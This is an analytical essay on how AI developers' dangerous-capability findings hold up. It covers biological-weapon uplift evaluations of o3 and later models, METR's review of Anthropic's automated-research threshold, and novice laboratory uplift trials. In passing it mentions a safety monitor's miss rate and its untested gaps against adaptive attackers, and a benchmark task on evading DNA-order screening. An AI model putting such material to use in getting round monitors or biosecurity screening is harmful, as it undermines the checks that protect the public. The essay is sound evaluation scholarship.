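| Multiple-choice questions on unwritten laboratory know-how | 80th percentile 63%, consensus 80% (PhD experts) | Above 63%, below 80% |

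The protocol test is the best evidence for OpenAI's conclusion, because most versions of o3 did worse than the median scientist. The exception was a version that could browse the web and did not refuse requests, and that version matters most for a capability threshold. However, OpenAI warned that the model might have seen online discussion of the questions, which OpenAI had adapted from a published set.

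On the know-how questions, o3 scored below the experts' consensus but above at least four in five of the individual experts. Novices seldom have a panel of specialists to consult, so a model that does worse than the panel but better than most of its members could still help them a great deal. None of the four tests measured how well novices do with o3.

OpenAI found that o3 could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat, but thought the added risk was limited because such experts already know a great deal. It gave no comparable argument for novices. The company also gave American and British government institutes early access to test o3's biological abilities. Its system card for o3 summarises three other outside assessments, none of them on biology, but does not include what the institutes found.

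### A harder virology test

In April 2025, the same month as OpenAI's finding, researchers from the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, the Center for AI Safety, MIT's Media Lab and the Brazilian university UFABC published results from the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT). They and virologists wrote questions about practical problems whose answers are hard to find online. A typical question describes a virus, the cells it is growing in, the conditions and what has gone wrong, and asks for the most likely cause; many include images. Chow reports in *AI Outsmarts Virus Experts in the Lab, Raising Biohazard Fears* that PhD-level virologists averaged 22.1 per cent on questions in their own specialities, while o3 scored 43.8 per cent and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro 37.6 per cent. The virologists could use the internet. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* cites a finding that current models troubleshoot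 virology protocols better than 94 per cent of the experts tested.

The scores look low partly because of the answer format. *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?* (Ho and Berg, 2025) explains that a model has to select every correct statement in a list and none of the incorrect ones. With five statements, someone who marked each one at random would be right about 3 per cent of the time (1 in 2⁵). A guesser would be right 20 per cent of the time if the task were to pick the only correct statement of the five.

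OpenAI had used that easier format for its own 350 virology questions, which also came from SecureBio. Every model in its comparison beat the human average, including GPT-4o, a much weaker model than o3, so the test couldn't show which models were close to a threshold. VCT showed the gap between o3 and the virologists much more clearly, but OpenAI had not denied that o3 had this ability. Its card had already reported that o3 beat the human average on questions of this kind.

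The result does not contradict the determination either, because the High threshold depends on a different comparison. VCT compares a model with virologists, whereas the threshold compares what novices could do with the model and with the tools of 2021. To infer the second from the first, you have to assume that a novice can describe the problem well enough to get a useful answer, spot a bad answer, carry out a good one by hand, and manage everything the test leaves out, such as obtaining materials. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), in which another developer reports results on the text-only questions, notes that VCT excludes explicitly hazardous material and measures knowledge "rather than end-to-end biological misuse capability". In *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals*, a SecureBio speaker explained that the organization designs each of its tests to measure one specific capability.

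It is also unclear how useful a model that scores 43.8 per cent would be in a laboratory. o3 got more than half the questions wrong, so it seems a poor guide for someone who can't tell good advice from bad. But the virologists got almost four-fifths wrong, and they can presumably still grow viruses. A written test doesn't capture how people in real work can try something, see what happens and try again.

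o3's VCT score removes one possible defence of the determination, that the model knew the theory of virology but not the practice. Ho and Berg think that a poor score on such tests is good evidence of low risk, while a high score is ambiguous. By that reasoning, o3's score removed a reason for reassurance but did not show that the model was dangerous. The evidence available in spring 2025 did not settle whether the determination was correct, and the published support for it was weak. Laboratory trials with novices provide more direct evidence.

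When Chow asked OpenAI about the VCT results, the company replied that it had released o3 with safeguards and that its monitor had caught 98.7 per cent of unsafe biological conversations in a thousand-hour exercise. That figure comes from a simulation in which the monitor missed 4 of 309 conversations that testers had flagged. OpenAI acknowledges in its system card that the simulation did not cover attackers who change their approach after the monitor blocks them. The company's reply about safeguards also does not address its determination, which concerned what o3 could do without them.

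### Reading three companies' reports

Stein-Perlman's *AI companies’ eval reports mostly don’t support their claims* applies the same kind of scrutiny to three developers. It criticizes OpenAI for reporting strong results for o3 and concluding that the model was below High, without explaining how the results supported that conclusion or what results would have changed it. Stein-Perlman slightly overstates the results, writing that o3 matched or substantially outperformed experts on three of the four tests. On the protocol test, only one version of o3 did, and only against the median. But OpenAI did not say which human baseline it considered decisive, so readers still can't tell whether o3 passed or failed.

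Google DeepMind said it placed Gemini 2.5 Pro below its threshold because the model did not yet "consistently or completely enable progress through key bottleneck stages". The only supporting results it published were scores on six multiple-choice tests, with no human scores for comparison. Stein-Perlman could not tell whether the company thought the model was weaker than an expert, or thought it was safe even if it was stronger. VCT provides part of the missing comparison, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored well above the virologists on it. Developers can publish such comparisons without revealing anything dangerous. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) reports that, on a 200-question molecular biology test from SecureBio, its model did about as well as human experts, who scored 33 per cent, and worse than rival models.

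Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 alongside a stronger model, Claude Opus 4. It applied its heavier safeguards to Opus 4 as a precaution, because it could not clearly rule out the dangerous capability, and placed Sonnet 4 below the threshold. Anthropic published more tests than the other two companies and gave cutoffs for many of them, but mostly did not explain what the cutoffs meant or which tests the decision depended on. It repeatedly pointed out that Sonnet 4 was weaker than Opus 4. Stein-Perlman notes that this does not show Sonnet 4 lacked the capability, since both models could be above the threshold.

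Some of the cutoffs were hard to make sense of. In one trial, people planned how to acquire a biological weapon with or without the model, and those who had only the internet scored 25 per cent. Ho and Berg point out that Anthropic's cutoff for significant additional risk was a fivefold improvement, or a score of 125 per cent. That is impossible unless the scale goes above 100, and Anthropic did not publish the range. Anthropic had also written, about the earlier Claude Sonnet 3.7, that a set of biology questions called LAB-Bench was so easy that it could no longer rule out the capability, yet it used LAB-Bench again for the Claude 4 models without mentioning this.

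Ho and Berg accept that companies can reasonably keep some information secret, because a detailed scoring guide for weapons questions might help someone build a weapon. But they doubt that this explains why companies leave out harmless details such as the range of a scale. A reader of Stein-Perlman's post defended Anthropic's high cutoffs, arguing that tests omit much of what makes real work hard, such as keeping track of a long project and learning along the way, so a model might need very high scores before it was useful to a novice. The same reader could not see why, on that view, Anthropic would treat Opus 4 as potentially dangerous but not Sonnet 4.

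A more basic disagreement concerns what to conclude from inconclusive tests. Ho and Berg consider OpenAI's High level and the Anthropic threshold in question to be quite similar, and o4-mini, the smaller model that OpenAI released with o3, to be broadly as capable as Opus 4. Yet OpenAI concluded that its models did not reach High, while Anthropic concluded that it could not rule the capability out. Ho and Berg think that existing tests gave no strong evidence that chatbots could enable amateurs to make biological weapons, but that Anthropic's precaution was largely justified anyway. Both views are compatible with o3 having been below High, but they are harder to reconcile with OpenAI's stating this as a finding.

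Readers of these reports still had similar complaints in 2026. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* found that outsiders could not reproduce several of Anthropic's strongest benchmark results, because the results depended on private methods, large computing budgets or configurations that the public can't use. It found similar practices at OpenAI and Google. The analysis covered benchmarks in general rather than biology.

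### The earlier dispute over o1-preview

Luca Righetti had raised similar doubts in October 2024, a month after OpenAI released o1-preview. OpenAI had found that the model could help experts plan a biological attack but could not meaningfully help novices. It reasoned that making a biological weapon "requires hands-on laboratory skills that the models cannot replace". OpenAI was developing a laboratory test with Los Alamos National Laboratory, but it released o1-preview before finishing that work and relied on three multiple-choice tests instead.

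Righetti proposed a standard for such substitute tests. If a test is clearly easier than helping a novice and a model clearly fails it, that failure supports the claim that the model can't help novices.

ProtocolQA is the original, multiple-choice version of the protocol test that OpenAI later used for o3. The final version of o1-preview scored 81 per cent on it, compared with about 79 per cent for human experts with access to Google. A near-final version scored 69 per cent on the questions about laboratory know-how, for which OpenAI gave no human score. The third test, Cloning Scenarios, asks about multi-step experiments that copy and combine pieces of DNA. The model scored 39 per cent on this test, about halfway between random guessing (20 per cent) and experts (60 per cent).

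o1-preview did fail the cloning test. The test has only 41 questions, which gives a margin of error of about 15 percentage points either way, but even at the top of that range the model scores below the experts. However, FutureHouse wrote the test to see whether AI could assist professional biologists, and Righetti argued that some weapons might require easier cloning than this, or none. A model could therefore fail the test and still be useful to a novice. The experts had also used DNA software that o1-preview did not have, so Righetti wondered whether the model would catch up with the same tools. The US AI Safety Institute gave o1-preview such tools a month later and found "no clear effect" on its cloning score.

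OpenAI never published a point-by-point answer, but the o3 card addresses some of the objections. For o3, the company turned the ProtocolQA questions into short-answer ones, which are harder and more realistic, and recruited its own scientists for comparison. It also published human scores for the know-how questions, which support one of Righetti's suspicions. If the questions and scoring had not changed, o1-preview's 69 per cent was above the 63 per cent scored by an expert at the 80th percentile, so OpenAI had cleared the model for novices partly on a test where it did better than most experts.

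Righetti concluded that the published results could not show whether o1-preview met OpenAI's definition of high risk, and that OpenAI itself might not know. Righetti did not argue that the model was dangerous, and credited the company with publishing enough detail for an outsider to check, which other developers had not done.

### RAND's argument that the risk was already higher

*Contemporary AI foundation models increase biological weapons risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025), published by the research organisation RAND, argues that safety assessments were underestimating the danger from models already in use. If this is right, some of the reassuring findings were false, not just badly supported.

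They think that assessors wrongly assumed that making a biological weapon requires tacit knowledge, meaning skills that people learn through practice and can't easily put into words. They also think assessors relied on benchmarks that overlook how AI can help both beginners and skilled people. To challenge the assumption about tacit knowledge, they cite a Norwegian ultranationalist with no formal expertise who synthesised explosives in 2011, along with past efforts to document how scientists construct viruses. They used these cases to draw up a list of "elements of success", such as acquiring materials and performing technical procedures, that a language model can describe in words.

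Brent and McKelvey then questioned three models from 2024 (Llama 3.1 405B, ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) about recovering live poliovirus from commercially available synthetic DNA, and judged the models' guidance accurate. They did not test o3, but their conclusion presumably extends to it because it was a stronger model than ChatGPT-4o.

*The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) made the opposing case six months before their first version appeared. It concluded that publicly available chatbots did not meaningfully increase the risk of an attack compared with the internet alone. It also stressed that getting information is only one step, because no harm occurs until someone has made, tested and released a physical agent.

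The Norwegian case does not fully answer this. Explosives present different practical problems from viruses, and one success is little evidence of how often people fail. His success without a chatbot suggests that written instructions can be enough, but if they are, it is less clear how much a model adds to them. People who share Brent and McKelvey's view can reply, as the *International AI Safety Report 2025* does, that a model makes the same information more detailed, more accessible and better fitted to the user's situation. How much difference that makes is an empirical question, and the conversations in the RAND paper can't answer it. They show what the models could tell two researchers, who may have got more out of the models than a novice would.

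Ho and Berg take a middle position. They report that expert virologists do not consider hands-on skill much more important than other obstacles, which partly supports Brent and McKelvey. But they also cite virologists who say that synthesising a virus requires a well-equipped laboratory that is expensive to run and hard to assemble unnoticed, and existing tests barely assess this. Using evidence from a laboratory trial, Rodriguez, Mak, Admans and colleagues later found in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (2026) that models from mid-2025 often gave novices wrong advice on steps that needed no manual skill. This counts partly against each side, because tacit knowledge was not the only barrier, but the models were also less reliable guides than the poliovirus conversations suggest.

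Brent and McKelvey's evidence is strongest against the claim that the 2024 models could not give accurate instructions. It is much weaker against the claim that matters for OpenAI's High level, which is that the models gave no meaningful uplift.

### Outside tests of models from 2026

By 2026, two of the three companies no longer claimed that their best models were below the lower biological threshold. *BioTIER* (2026), which introduces a test of whether models refuse dangerous biology requests, summarises the companies' positions. OpenAI classified GPT-5.5 as High. Anthropic kept its heavier safeguards on Claude Opus 4.8 because the model could plausibly help people with basic technical backgrounds. It judged the model to be below its higher threshold, which concerns helping experts with novel weapons. Google DeepMind still placed Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro below its critical level,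 but Gemini 3 Pro reached the alert threshold, and the company added precautionary safeguards to both models.

Outside tests from that year bear on these findings only indirectly. *ABC-Bench* (2026), a set of biology tasks for AI agents, showed that models already match or exceed experts on some of the tasks. Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, tested seven agents and found that they could take the first steps in using specialised biological software, which might reduce the expertise a weapons designer needs. They called for further tests of whether agents can design things with it. Neither result shows that a person gets further with one of these agents than without one.

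SecureBio examined GPT-6.2 Astra before OpenAI released it in November 2026. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), OpenAI supplied a version with no biological safeguards and suggested ways to get the best performance from it, but SecureBio chose the methods. Another version, with only the outer filters switched off, scored about 61 per cent on VCT, against 21.6 per cent for experts and about 58 per cent for the earlier GPT-6 Astra. That version of GPT-6.2 Astra scored about the same on a revised VCT that is harder to pass with shortcuts. The second result matters because developers can optimise a model for a benchmark without improving the underlying ability, as the review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) warns.

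Results on SecureBio's other tests were mixed. GPT-6.2 Astra improved slightly on questions about human pathogens and did worse on molecular biology. The version without safeguards scored 69.8 per cent on a task about evading the checks that companies run on DNA orders, compared with 72.8 per cent for GPT-6 Astra. SecureBio concluded that biological capability had not undergone a distinct step change. If GPT-6 Astra was well below a given threshold, this is some evidence that GPT-6.2 Astra did not cross it, but it is not evidence of where GPT-6 Astra stood.

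Tests like VCT are also poorly suited to the higher thresholds. Experts need help discovering something new, and a model can know more than most virologists without being able to provide that help. Some newer tests come closer. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes one in which the model predicts the results of 21 unpublished experiments from seven academics, and another in which it invents computational methods for biology. OpenAI describes these two tests, both its own, as exploratory. An outside group, Sequitur Research, measured how much of a simulated laboratory workflow the model could carry out on its own with harmless organisms.

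An outside result on one model can also affect a finding about a later one. Anthropic acknowledged that Opus 4.8 without safeguards would probably match or exceed Opus 4.7 in abilities relevant to biological risk. If someone showed that Opus 4.7 had crossed the threshold for novel weapons, the finding that Opus 4.8 had not crossed it would be very hard to defend.

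## The outside review of Anthropic's findings on automated AI research

METR checked two of Anthropic's findings in 2026. It had far better access than the researchers who questioned OpenAI's finding on o3, who had only the system card and their own tests to work from. For the second finding, METR spent eleven weeks with Anthropic's staff and internal data.

Both findings concern automated AI research, in which AI systems build better AI systems. The worry is that a company whose models help build their successors could advance faster than anyone can assess the risks. In February 2026 Anthropic rated this risk as very low. In August it wrote that AI was speeding up its research but had not yet doubled the pace.

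### The February finding and the staff survey

Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report covered Claude Opus 4.6 and the company's less capable models. The company concluded that the risk of any of them causing a catastrophe by automating research, in AI or any other field, was very low. Its evidence included a survey of its own staff about how they used the model.

Anthropic gave METR the report and some non-public material. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, published in May 2026, said that Anthropic's report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because it had too few respondents, its questions were too coarse, and its framing could have influenced the answers. METR's earlier research had also shown that people find it hard to give well-calibrated answers to such surveys.

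Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a no, which can matter in a small survey. Suppose a company asks ten employees whether a model could replace a junior researcher, and records ten noes. By the same arithmetic as for ten failed attempts at a task, up to 26 per cent of the whole staff might say yes. If one of those noes was actually a blank from someone who would have said yes, the limit rises to 39 per cent. A larger survey would narrow the range, but it would still measure what employees believe rather than what the model can do.

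METR's objection to the reasoning was more serious. Anthropic had argued that its models could not fully automate research. That argument doesn't address the risk that models might speed research up a great deal before they can fully automate it, and that the speed-up could itself contribute to a catastrophe.

METR agreed with Anthropic's rating because of evidence that had appeared since the release of Opus 4.6. It would probably have disagreed based only on the evidence in the report. METR's own evaluations indicated that the model could not do research and development in key domains, and nobody had publicly reported that it had automated one. The evaluations are better evidence than the lack of reports, since a company that had automated part of its research might well not disclose it. METR's separate estimate of the model's time horizon is also consistent with the rating, since Opus 4.6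 completed about half of software tasks that take a person 12 hours, and research projects usually take months.

The February determination was therefore right but poorly supported. Anthropic could not have relied on METR's later evidence when it published the rating. By the time METR finished its review, Anthropic was preparing changes to the public report, so METR wrote a second review that covered the changes and reached the same overall verdict. METR (2026) advised readers to use the first review, which assessed the report as Anthropic originally supplied it.

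### The factor-of-two test

Anthropic published its next Risk Report on 14 August 2026, covering its models as of 15 July. By then it had revised its threshold for automated AI research, along with the one for novel biological and chemical weapons. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, paraphrases the new threshold, which Anthropic calls "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI", as two conditions:

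1. Anthropic observes or expects that overall capabilities are improving at double the best pace it had sustained before AI made much difference to the research.
2. The increase is plausibly due to AI automating the research, rather than to faster growth in computing power or other inputs.

A threshold of this kind covers the gap that METR found in the February argument, because research can double in speed long before it is fully automated. But it is harder to check than a threshold for hacking or biology, because it describes how fast a company is advancing, and evaluators can't settle that by rerunning the same model with better tools. Measuring a rate also takes months of data, and evaluators must choose an earlier period to compare it with.

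In the public report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) describes this as a comparison with how fast the work would go without AI. Cotra's paraphrase uses a slightly different test, comparing the present with the past.

Anthropic was also less confident than it had been in February. Going by METR's two reviews, the risk rating for automated research rose from very low to low, as did Anthropic's rating for misaligned models in high-stakes settings. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) instead reports that the research rating stayed at low, but that Anthropic was less confident in it. Anthropic's best task-based evaluations had saturated, meaning the models scored too well for the tests to measure further improvement.

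According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic expressed even more doubt in the private version of the report, which it shared with METR. Its central estimate of the speedup was just below two, and it thought this was more likely too high than too low. But it also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that progress had sped up 1.97 times by one leading indicator. It thought "roughly two" would have been more informative for readers than "less than two".

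The public sentence accurately stated Anthropic's best guess, but it left out the more useful fact that Anthropic could not rule out having crossed the threshold. Anthropic could have made a precautionary determination about its own research, as OpenAI had done for Astra a week earlier.

Without METR, the difference between the two versions might never have become known. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's directors, can request an external review of a Risk Report. Mowshowitz noted in *Anthropic Risk Report* that it had not done so for this one.

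### What METR could see

METR published two documents on 5 November. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low. But it thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's "early warning threshold", apparently the factor-of-two test. The two judgments are compatible because a company can double its pace of research without being close to a catastrophe.

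The other document, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), estimates how much faster Anthropic was improving its models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the work. METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic supplied free tokens, which METR used mostly to analyse data.

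Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) described METR's access as "employee-like", but Anthropic could turn down individual requests, and METR neither asked for nor received the chance to use unreleased models itself. METR therefore relied on Anthropic's own scores for them.

Even so, METR had more independence than in its previous work on Anthropic's models. For a preliminary assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September, METR (2026) relied mainly on what Anthropic told it: scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. METR also ran a few tests over ten business days. Anthropic could edit METR's summary, though METR approved the final text. For the November review, METR controlled its methods and conclusions, and Anthropic could remove only non-public information.

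Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, though METR could publish its main conclusions about risk. METR was also allowed to disclose where Anthropic had made redactions, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

### How METR estimated the acceleration

The evidence that METR could publish is mostly about a composite score. Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into one number for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Anthropic has its own version, known as AECI, which uses hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. The method estimates the ability of every model and the difficulty of every benchmark at the same time. In its basic form, the predicted score of a model with ability *C* on a benchmark of difficulty *D* is

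score = σ(α(*C* − *D*)),

where σ is the same logistic function as in METR's time horizons, and α sets how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. A model that does well on hard benchmarks gets a high *C*, even if it never took the easy ones.

METR then compared how fast the scores rose from March 2024 to October 2025 with how fast they rose from October 2025 to October 2026. It could date an unreleased model by the day most Anthropic employees got access to it. The forum post *dprkay's Shortform* (2026) gives the recent trend as 29 points a year. METR estimated that this was 1.9 times the earlier rate, which implies that scores had previously risen by about 15 points a year.

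| METR's estimate | Recent pace as a multiple of the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| AECI, main analysis | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| AECI, other ways of doing the analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |
| Overall judgment, using redacted evidence as well | About 2, though 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

The 95 per cent interval understates the uncertainty. According to Brinsa, it allows for error in each model's score but not for the choice of models in the fit. The wider range comes from changing the assumption about how task difficulty is distributed. Ability on this scale has no natural unit, so an evaluator has to decide whether a ten-point gain at the top is as much progress as a ten-point gain at the bottom. If it is less, the recent acceleration is smaller than it looks. Most of the alternatives METR tried fitted the data about equally well, so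 the data give little reason to prefer 1.9 to the other figures.

Including other developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. METR offered two explanations but could not tell which was correct. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later gains and mean that the true acceleration was smaller than 1.9. Alternatively, Anthropic's models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models.

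In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks one can argue from Anthropic's public models alone that capabilities jumped once, with the first Mythos model, and otherwise improved at the old rate, but that this argument fails when the unreleased models are included. Anthropic's own published estimates had also been rising, and Mowshowitz cites at least 1.5 in the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 and about 1.7 in a later one.

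There may have been both a jump and a lasting acceleration. *dprkay's Shortform*, which used Opus 5.5 to redraw METR's graph in several ways, found that the data also fit a jump at Mythos followed by a trend 1.63 times as steep as before. On that reading, the lasting acceleration would be real but well below a factor of two.

METR based its overall judgment of "about twice" on more than AECI. Most, but not all, of the team accepted it after also seeing the evidence that Anthropic redacted. The judgment applies only to well-specified tasks, where someone can state what counts as success and grade the result. There is little sign that METR expected this result. Mowshowitz writes that its team had not anticipated a substantial acceleration, and that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted only 1.15 to 1.3 for the year.

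### How much of it was due to AI

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration in Anthropic's progress, but it was much less sure about the remaining causes. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports METR's tentative estimate that AI assistance accounted for about 80 per cent of the acceleration by October 2026. METR thought other factors had probably played a larger part in late 2025.

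In the interviews that METR could describe, one researcher recalled that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and said that they now tried far more of them. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest cause of the speed-up. Anthropic's staff did not agree on how much of the speed-up was due to AI.

Progress has also sped up before for a different reason. In April 2026, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* reported strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Another such advance in training methods might look the same on a graph of AECI scores whether or not AI had helped discover it. Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for attributing most of the recent acceleration to AI, so readers can't judge how well METR ruled out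 explanations like this.

The 80 per cent figure matters because there are two versions of the factor-of-two test. Suppose that Anthropic's pace has doubled from 1 to 2, and that AI accounts for 80 per cent of the increase. Without AI, the pace would have been 1.2, so AI would be making progress 2 ÷ 1.2 ≈ 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be, which is below two. Anthropic could therefore have crossed the threshold in Cotra's paraphrase while its public statement, as Benzinga describes it, remained true. For AI alone to double the pace, with the same 80 per cent share, the total pace would have to reach about 2.7 times the old rate, which is just inside METR's interval.

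### Faster researchers and faster progress

Some of the numbers in this dispute describe how much work each researcher gets done, and these are always larger than the others. In informal emoji polls on Anthropic's Slack in October, employees said the best internal model made them about 12 times faster on average. METR treated the result as very loose evidence.

Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted version, explains why a large speed-up for researchers might only double the company's progress. Capabilities grow through larger training runs and better algorithms. If the two contribute equally and training compute keeps growing at the same rate, algorithms have to improve three times as fast to double overall progress, since (1 + 3) ÷ 2 = 2. Cotra allows for anything from two to three times.

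Researchers also need computing power for their experiments. Cotra assumes that labour and experimental compute are about equally important, so that algorithmic progress grows with the square root of labour:

algorithmic progress ∝ √(labour × experimental compute).

With the same compute for experiments, making algorithmic progress two to three times as fast requires four to nine times as much effective labour. Cotra raises this to roughly ten because new ideas become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. This is close to the employees' own estimate of 12. However, Cotra chose the simple model and its weights, and describes the result as very uncertain, so the agreement could be a coincidence.

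The same model helps interpret an argument that Kwa (2026), another METR researcher, had made in July, before Anthropic's August report. Anthropic had reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Assuming each line was as useful as before, Kwa calculated that coding agents alone had more than doubled the effective output of Anthropic's researchers. Others at METR disagreed with him.

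If Kwa was right and the true figure was, for example, two, then in Cotra's model algorithms would improve √2 ≈ 1.4 times as fast, and total progress would be only about 1.2 times as fast. Kwa's result therefore does not show that Anthropic had crossed its threshold. It would conflict with the August statement only if Anthropic's phrase about faster research referred to its researchers' output, which the phrase is vague enough to allow.

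### Had Anthropic crossed the threshold?

Cotra concluded from METR's assessment and the wording of Anthropic's policy that the company had already crossed the threshold. METR found that progress had roughly doubled and that AI was probably the main reason, which are the two conditions for crossing it.

Anthropic came close to agreeing in the first week of November, when it wrote in its S-1, the document a US company files before it sells shares to the public, that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Companies tend to list risks broadly in these filings because investors can sue over omissions, so the statement is not an admission that Anthropic had crossed the threshold. But it is hard to reconcile with Anthropic having been comfortably below the threshold in July.

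Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's co-founder and Responsible Scaling Officer, replied on X to METR's findings. Brinsa reports that he wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own and that AI was speeding up the company's research, "but it's hard to say exactly how much". He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them, saying the details were commercially sensitive and could help other laboratories go faster. In the remarks Brinsa quotes, he did not dispute METR's view that the July models had plausibly crossed the threshold.

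However, METR's estimate differs from the threshold in three ways. One is that the threshold concerns overall progress in capabilities, while METR measured progress on well-specified tasks. If Anthropic's models are improving more slowly at open-ended work, such as choosing which experiment to run next, overall progress may not have doubled.

METR also used a different baseline, the average rate from March 2024 to October 2025, whereas the threshold refers to the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much. Brinsa notes that Anthropic had a relatively slow stretch before late 2025, which could inflate the later increase. If Anthropic had once sustained 18 points a year, for example, 29 points a year would be only 1.6 times its fastest earlier rate. METR's comparison could also understate the increase, because AI may already have been raising the baseline rate by 2025.

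The third gap is that Anthropic's statement was about its models on 15 July, while METR's estimate runs to October. Mowshowitz attributes the rise from about 1.7 to 1.9 to the addition of recent internal models. Some of these may date from after the August report. METR also thought AI's share of the acceleration had grown over the year. Both conditions may therefore have been met in October but not in July.

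The two parts of the August finding need separate verdicts. METR, which saw the private report and much of the data behind it, supports the rating of catastrophic risk as low. Outsiders can't check that agreement in detail, but the rating has held up so far. The statement that Anthropic had not reached a factor of two is unresolved. If better evidence shows that the company had already passed two in July, the determination was wrong when made, because Anthropic had the relevant data and had written that this was plausible. If it had not, the determination was right but poorly supported, since readers couldn't tell from the public report how close the estimate was. Even if Anthropic reached a factor of two in the autumn, "later overtaken" would be the wrong description, because the newer models that raised its pace were not the ones it had assessed.

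More data on the same questions may not settle this soon. METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that Anthropic's researchers were also significantly uncertain about it. Publishing that evidence would let other people test METR's reasoning, which METR says readers currently have to trust "much more than would be ideal", but it would not necessarily give them a precise figure for July.

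## Trials that measure how much AI helps people

Most biological thresholds concern uplift, so the most direct way to check a determination is to give the model to some people, withhold it from others, and compare how well they do. Such a trial measures what people do with the model's answers and how far they get without them. A question-and-answer benchmark tests the model on its own, so inferring uplift from a benchmark score requires guessing both.

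In a randomised uplift trial, the organisers randomly assign people to a group that gets the model or a group that gets only baseline resources, usually the internet with AI tools blocked. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average in ability and motivation, so a large enough difference in results is probably due to the model. The organisers choose the measure of success in advance so that they can't later pick whichever comparison looks best. Anthropic gives similar reasons for running trials, arguing that developers should measure a model's usefulness against the most accessible alternative, the internet.

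Such trials were rare in 2025. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), a July comparison of seven AI companies, lists one trial by Anthropic and none by the other six.

### A trial in a real laboratory

The main evidence comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, by Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026). They recruited 153 people in the Boston area, mostly undergraduates, who had at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. Earlier laboratory studies of this kind were short or had at most ten participants.

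Everyone took a four-hour course on using language models. An independent statistician then randomly assigned 77 people to use AI as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. They worked in a fully equipped laboratory for four hours a day over eight weeks, from June to August 2025. The organisers gave them goals but no procedures, and let them try each task as often as they liked. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

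The AI group could use any model from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. At the start, the models included o3, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 and the Gemini 2.5 models. GPT-5 was available for roughly the last two weeks.

The five tasks together modelled the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence, but the organisers kept the tasks separate and used a harmless virus. The main outcome was how many people completed all three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus.

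| Task | Internet only | Internet and AI | Ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes | 77.6% | 81.8% | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) |
| Growing cells (core) | 55.3% | 68.8% | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 18.4% | 15.6% | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) |
| Producing the virus (core) | 11.8% | 18.2% | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) |
| Measuring RNA | 6.6% | 10.4% | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) |
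| **All three core tasks** | **6.6%** | **5.2%** | **0.79 (0.24 to 2.62)** |

Five people in the internet group completed the core tasks, compared with four in the AI group. None of the differences in the table is statistically significant, though cell growth came close (P = 0.059). Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, the difference in cell growth was significant, at 79.7 against 62.5 per cent (P = 0.025). This is weaker evidence than its P value suggests, because Hong and colleagues did not correct for testing four tasks. Four independent tests have about a 19 per cent chance of producing at least one significant result when AI makes no difference.

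Other measures favoured the AI group more consistently. Its members succeeded at growing cells about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues also divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of them, the share of people who reached the step was higher in the AI group. Using a statistical model that pooled all five tasks, they estimated that AI multiplied the success rate on a typical task by 1.4, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They turned to this analysis because so few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the outcome they had chosen in advance.

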